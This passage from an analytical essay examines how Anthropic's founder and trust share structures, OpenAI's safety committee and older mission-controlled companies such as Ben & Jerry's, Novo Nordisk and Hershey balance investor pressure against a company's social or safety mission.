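The founders have far more money at stake than any of these directors. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering and kept about 240 million, including options and restricted stock units. Each founder's remaining stake is about 1.4 percent of the company, or roughly $20 billion at the expected valuation. By comparison, Dario Amodei's pay in 2025 was nearly $18 million, most of it in stock and options.

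All seven co-founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes. (Some accounts say 80 percent of their wealth, which is nearly the same because most of their money is in Anthropic.) If a safety delay lowered the share price by 10 percent, a founder's stake would lose about $2 billion. If the founder keeps the pledge, charities would bear $1.6 billion of that loss and the founder $400 million. The pledge therefore removes most of the personal cost of caution, but the remaining loss is still large enough to influence almost anyone.

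It also doesn't make the founder indifferent to the other $1.6 billion, because people who plan to give away a fortune usually care about what it will achieve. A founder who believes the money could save many lives has a respectable reason to want a higher share price, and may feel less guilty about wanting it than if the money were for personal use. Charities that received FTX's money faced a similar temptation.

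A founder's pledge to give away shares in ten years does little about conflicts in decisions made before then, because the founder still owns the shares. A founder who gave them now to a charity free to sell them and invest in something else would have a smaller conflict. Dario Amodei has given some shares to donor-advised funds, but he kept irrevocable rights to vote about 4.6 million of them, so giving away those shares reduced his wealth but not his votes.

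The Class F share almost completely separates the founders' control of Anthropic from their financial stake in it. Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they sell too many shares, but according to Lichtenberg they can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their place. The advantage is that founders who had kept the pledge would control Anthropic with a fifth of their present stake, and so would have less reason to favour the share price. In an ordinary company, a founder who gave away most of their stock would lose control to investors who care about little besides the share price.

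Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of its Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth around $75 billion. The shares have no votes, so the fund cannot press for growth as an ordinary large shareholder could. But it gives everyone at Anthropic another charitable reason to want a high share price.

### Investors on the outside, founders on the inside

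The trust's main strength is that no investor can take over the board. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote for any directors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt by shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which summarises a CNBC report. A fund could not make Anthropic release its models faster by buying a large stake.

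An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, questioned whether the trust had any real power, since stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, viewed the same provision more favourably. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the threat of removal makes the arrangement workable because trustees can push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

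Fried is probably right that trustees whom nobody could remove would frighten investors, and might do serious damage if they were foolish. But trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object can prevail only on issues that investors don't care much about. Both comments came before Anthropic disclosed the founders' special share. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, outside investors have lost most of their ability to threaten it, and the critics' worry applies to insiders instead.

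The protection against investors also depends less on the trust than it seems to. As long as the founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote, investors could not elect a majority of the board even without the trust. For now, the trust mainly limits the founders, but it is weakest in that role. It can fill three board seats without them, but its fourth director needs the consent of a committee they are expected to control, and they may be able to change the trust's powers with their employees' help.

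This balance would change if most founders left. Once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The Class T share does not expire, so trustees who have little power over the founders today could one day be the main limit on investors' power over Anthropic. That may be decades away, so the trustees' habits in the meantime matter, including how quickly they fill empty seats.

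The trust has been slow to fill vacancies so far. In October 2026 two of its own five places were vacant until Stubbs filled one. The list of directors' holdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus has only six names, so Kreps's seat on the board was apparently still empty at the listing, six months after he left it. Choosing directors is the trustees' only strong power, and the missing director left them without a majority for half a year, though a careful search takes time and the rules for this seat were about to change.

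The strongest evidence that the trustees have influenced Anthropic is the public record of their board appointments. The trust chose four directors, two of whom now run the board's safety committee. There is no public sign that the founders opposed any of the four, so the appointments do not show whether the trust would insist on a director the founders disliked.

The evidence for influence through advice is much weaker. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, but does not describe any particular decision. Anthropic has made some sacrifices for safety. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and paused training for a month. It also chose not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. The trustees may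 have encouraged some of these choices, but Anthropic does not credit them with any in its published explanations.

The work of OpenAI's safety committee is better documented, but only because its chairman had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit about delays the committee had requested. Anthropic's trustees have not had to describe their work in a comparable lawsuit, so they may have done more than outsiders know. They could publish a short yearly account of the advice they gave and whether the company followed it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor.

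## What older mission-controlled companies show

OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to show how a mission-controlled company behaves over decades. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, has operated since 2000 under an agreement that put an independent board in charge of its social mission. Foundations have controlled Danish companies such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk for generations.

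### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought it the next year. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms of the sale. Unilever became the only shareholder, appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. It filled two of the 11 board seats, and independent directors who chose their own successors held the other nine. Only a majority of these independent directors could have one of them removed.

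The independent directors were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block any licence or other use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. They also allocated the company's charitable contributions, but had no other power over its money or staff.

Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for about 20 years. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. The board also released flavours to support progressive causes such as climate action, which probably did little harm to sales among customers who liked the brand's politics.

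### The decision on sales in the West Bank

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling in the territories, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had the company add, against the board's wishes, that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

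At least half a dozen American states with laws against boycotts of Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by selling him the Israeli business, with the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever announced that he would sell the ice cream throughout Israel and the West Bank as the business's full owner. He no longer needed a licence renewal, so the directors could not use their power over licences to stop him.

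According to Unilever, a court refused the directors' request for an injunction against the sale. The directors also sued for breach of the 2000 agreement and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides soon disagreed over these payments too. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had acted reasonably in rejecting Mittal's first choices. The directors sued again that November, adding claims of censorship over Gaza.

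Unilever then separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025 and kept 19.9 percent of it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum applied a new nine-year term limit retroactively, which removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had ties to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

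On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the plaintiffs' ten claims and part of an eighth. He reasoned that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. The following week the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, its charitable arm. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

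Magnum has since filed counterclaims against Mittal, alleging among other things that she channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyer called the filing part of a campaign to intimidate her. Mittal is suing the companies for defamation, and Eslinger's (2026) *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* reports that a judge said in October he was unlikely to dismiss that case. Rules against owning shares would not prevent the kind of conflict alleged in the counterclaims, because a director without shares may still run an organisation that wants the company's money.

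Ben & Jerry's still takes political positions. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to recent stands on voting rights and refugees and to a flavour promoted with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". Cohen says the company now shies away from criticising the Trump administration, though it did so over mail-in voting that same week. For most of 2026, the company had no independent directors who could insist on a position that Magnum disliked.

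### How much harm the directors did

Fried and Reiter call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer only to themselves. They argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's caused "double trouble" by harming investors and achieving the opposite of their own aims. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason to check the paper's claims carefully.

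The harm to investors was real, but Fried and Reiter probably overstate it. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the fall was due to rising commodity prices, according to the headline of the article they cite. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the headline they cite for it refers to a debacle over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are better evidence of harm, because they followed directly from the board's decision.

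The harm to the mission is easier to see. The directors wanted Ben & Jerry's out of the West Bank, but its former licensee can now sell it there indefinitely. They did achieve some separation, as the board said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022) that products sold by the new owner "should not be confused" with the company's own. They also obtained a promise of money for Palestinian farmers. These gains were small, and the directors eventually lost their seats.

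The failure was partly one of competence. The directors may not have understood the limits of their power, as Fried and Reiter suggest, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about the result. The agreement also left gaps. The directors could veto a licence but could not stop Unilever from selling the business. The OpenAI Foundation can veto sales of material assets, which closes that gap on paper.

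### Companies controlled by foundations

A foundation can control a company for decades without a fight of this kind. The arrangements below come from Fried and Reiter's paper:

| Company | Who holds control | Who receives the profits | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which appoints a majority of the directors | All shareholders, including the foundation | Yes |
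| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80 percent of the votes | All shareholders, including the trust, which supports a school | Yes |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93 percent of the votes | Mostly a charitable foundation with about 94 percent of the shares | No |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the voting shares | A nonprofit with all the other shares | No |
| Mozilla | The Mozilla Foundation | The Mozilla Foundation | No |

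These foundations receive profit as dividends on their shares and spend it on research, schools or other causes. Hershey's trustees choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board from its own members. Carlsberg's foundation directors therefore answer to a body outside the company that isn't an investor, an arrangement that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has.

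The economist Steen Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann have studied the Danish companies for years. Earlier research had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary owners, which surprised economists, because nobody at a foundation gains much financially from supervising managers well. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen linked better financial performance to "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the people who run the business. Thomsen and three co-authors reported in 2018 that foundation-owned companies also survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often.

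These comparisons do not show that foundation control caused the success. A founder usually gives a foundation a company that is already profitable, so businesses that failed early are not in the sample. A company that nobody can take over also tends to survive longer under its own name, even if a buyer would have run it better. The finding on separate boards has a similar weakness, since a large and healthy company can more easily find enough good people for two boards.

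Even so, the finding is evidence against OpenAI's use of overlapping boards. It bears only indirectly on safety, because Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance rather than loyalty to a mission.

Hershey gives a rough idea of what a controlling charity can cost investors. In 2002 its trust announced that it would sell its controlling stake, then dropped the plan after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that, after adjusting for market movements, Hershey's shares gained more than 25 percent on the first announcement and lost nearly 12 percent when the trust abandoned the sale. They concluded that the trust's control was holding down the company's value, though part of the rise was presumably the premium any buyer pays for control. The attorney general was running for governor at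 the time, so the official who enforces a charity's purpose can have a secondary interest too.

Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the bodies that control those companies need them to make money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give the company a stable basis and to support research, hospitals and humanitarian work, and all but the first of these aims require a steady flow of cash. Their argument is mostly right. A foundation with humanitarian aims could object to the price of a medicine, but those aims don't oblige it to. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation must sometimes be willing to stop OpenAI Group from making money.

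### Too weak or too reckless

*Amoral Drift*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on why OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023, argues that social purpose tends to lose to profit because employees and suppliers with a financial stake can put pressure on the board. Ben & Jerry's fits the outcome this theory predicts better than it fits the explanation. Its directors became more willing to impose costs on Unilever over time, and the owners defeated them by selling an asset and rewriting the bylaws, without needing employees to threaten to leave. The foundation-owned companies hardly test the theory, since a foundation that lives on dividends has little reason to resist profit.

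Weiss argues that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's must change decisions without driving away the money and talent that responsible development needs. He doubts that outsiders committed to the public interest can change decisions, because they lack leverage and often know less than the company's founders. The Ben & Jerry's case supports both reasons. Its directors depended on Unilever for money and staff, and they chose a policy that Israeli law apparently made impossible to carry out as planned.

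Weiss's concern about money looks weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised tens of billions of dollars with such structures in place. But investors insisted that OpenAI end its profit caps, and a less successful startup might not be able to raise money on these terms. Weiss does not think the idea is doomed, but he suggests that such structures may be better at advertising a company's commitment to safety than at enforcing it.

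Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much, as well as too little as critics usually fear, because no investor can dismiss them and no incentive rewards them for serving the mission well. They count only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors had no way to remove the guardians at the first two, and both companies had a public crisis. Fried and Reiter say the stockholders' override in Anthropic's original design lowered the risk there.

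Two cases are a small sample, and OpenAI fits the pattern only in part, because the crisis of November 2023 did its investors no lasting harm. The directors did fail by their own standard, since Altman kept his job, and Sutskever and the technology chief Mira Murati, who both had a reputation for caring about safety, later founded competing companies. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would be safer today if the board had never tried to remove Altman.

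The fear that guardians will do too little is compatible with the fear that they will do too much. The directors of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's had enough formal power to start a fight but too little practical power to win it. OpenAI's old board had full legal control and still lost, as did the Ben & Jerry's board, which had only limited powers. Making it easier for investors to dismiss guardians would prevent such fights, mostly because guardians would give in sooner. Giving guardians their own staff, money and right to sue would address this practical weakness directly, but investors would then have more to fear from a bad decision by the guardians.

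Self-appointed boards also change over time. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served on its board before the sale, and Fried and Reiter point out that nobody in 2000 would have expected their successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members also choose their successors, could change in the same way. The current members' good conduct is therefore weak evidence of how the members in 2045 will behave.

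### What AI developers lack

The successful foundation-owned companies have advantages that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot copy. Novo Nordisk and Hershey have long earned steady profits, so their foundations seldom need to please new investors. Anthropic made its first operating profit only in 2026, and OpenAI still relies on huge funding rounds.

Older companies also needed far less capital to grow. Ben & Jerry's paid for a new factory in 1984 by selling $750,000 of shares to people in Vermont. Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 was more than 80,000 times as large. Needing so little capital let the founders of Ben & Jerry's keep control for another 16 years, but the company still sold itself when its shares did badly.

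The most important difference is that the mission conflicts with sales less often at these older companies than it may at an AI company. A drug company's foundation can fund medical research from profits on medicine, and a political ice cream flavour also promotes the brand. The Ben & Jerry's board went two decades before it openly fought its owner over a decision that would cost the company significant sales, and it lost. The delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee suggest that an AI company may face such a decision whenever it has a new model ready to release.
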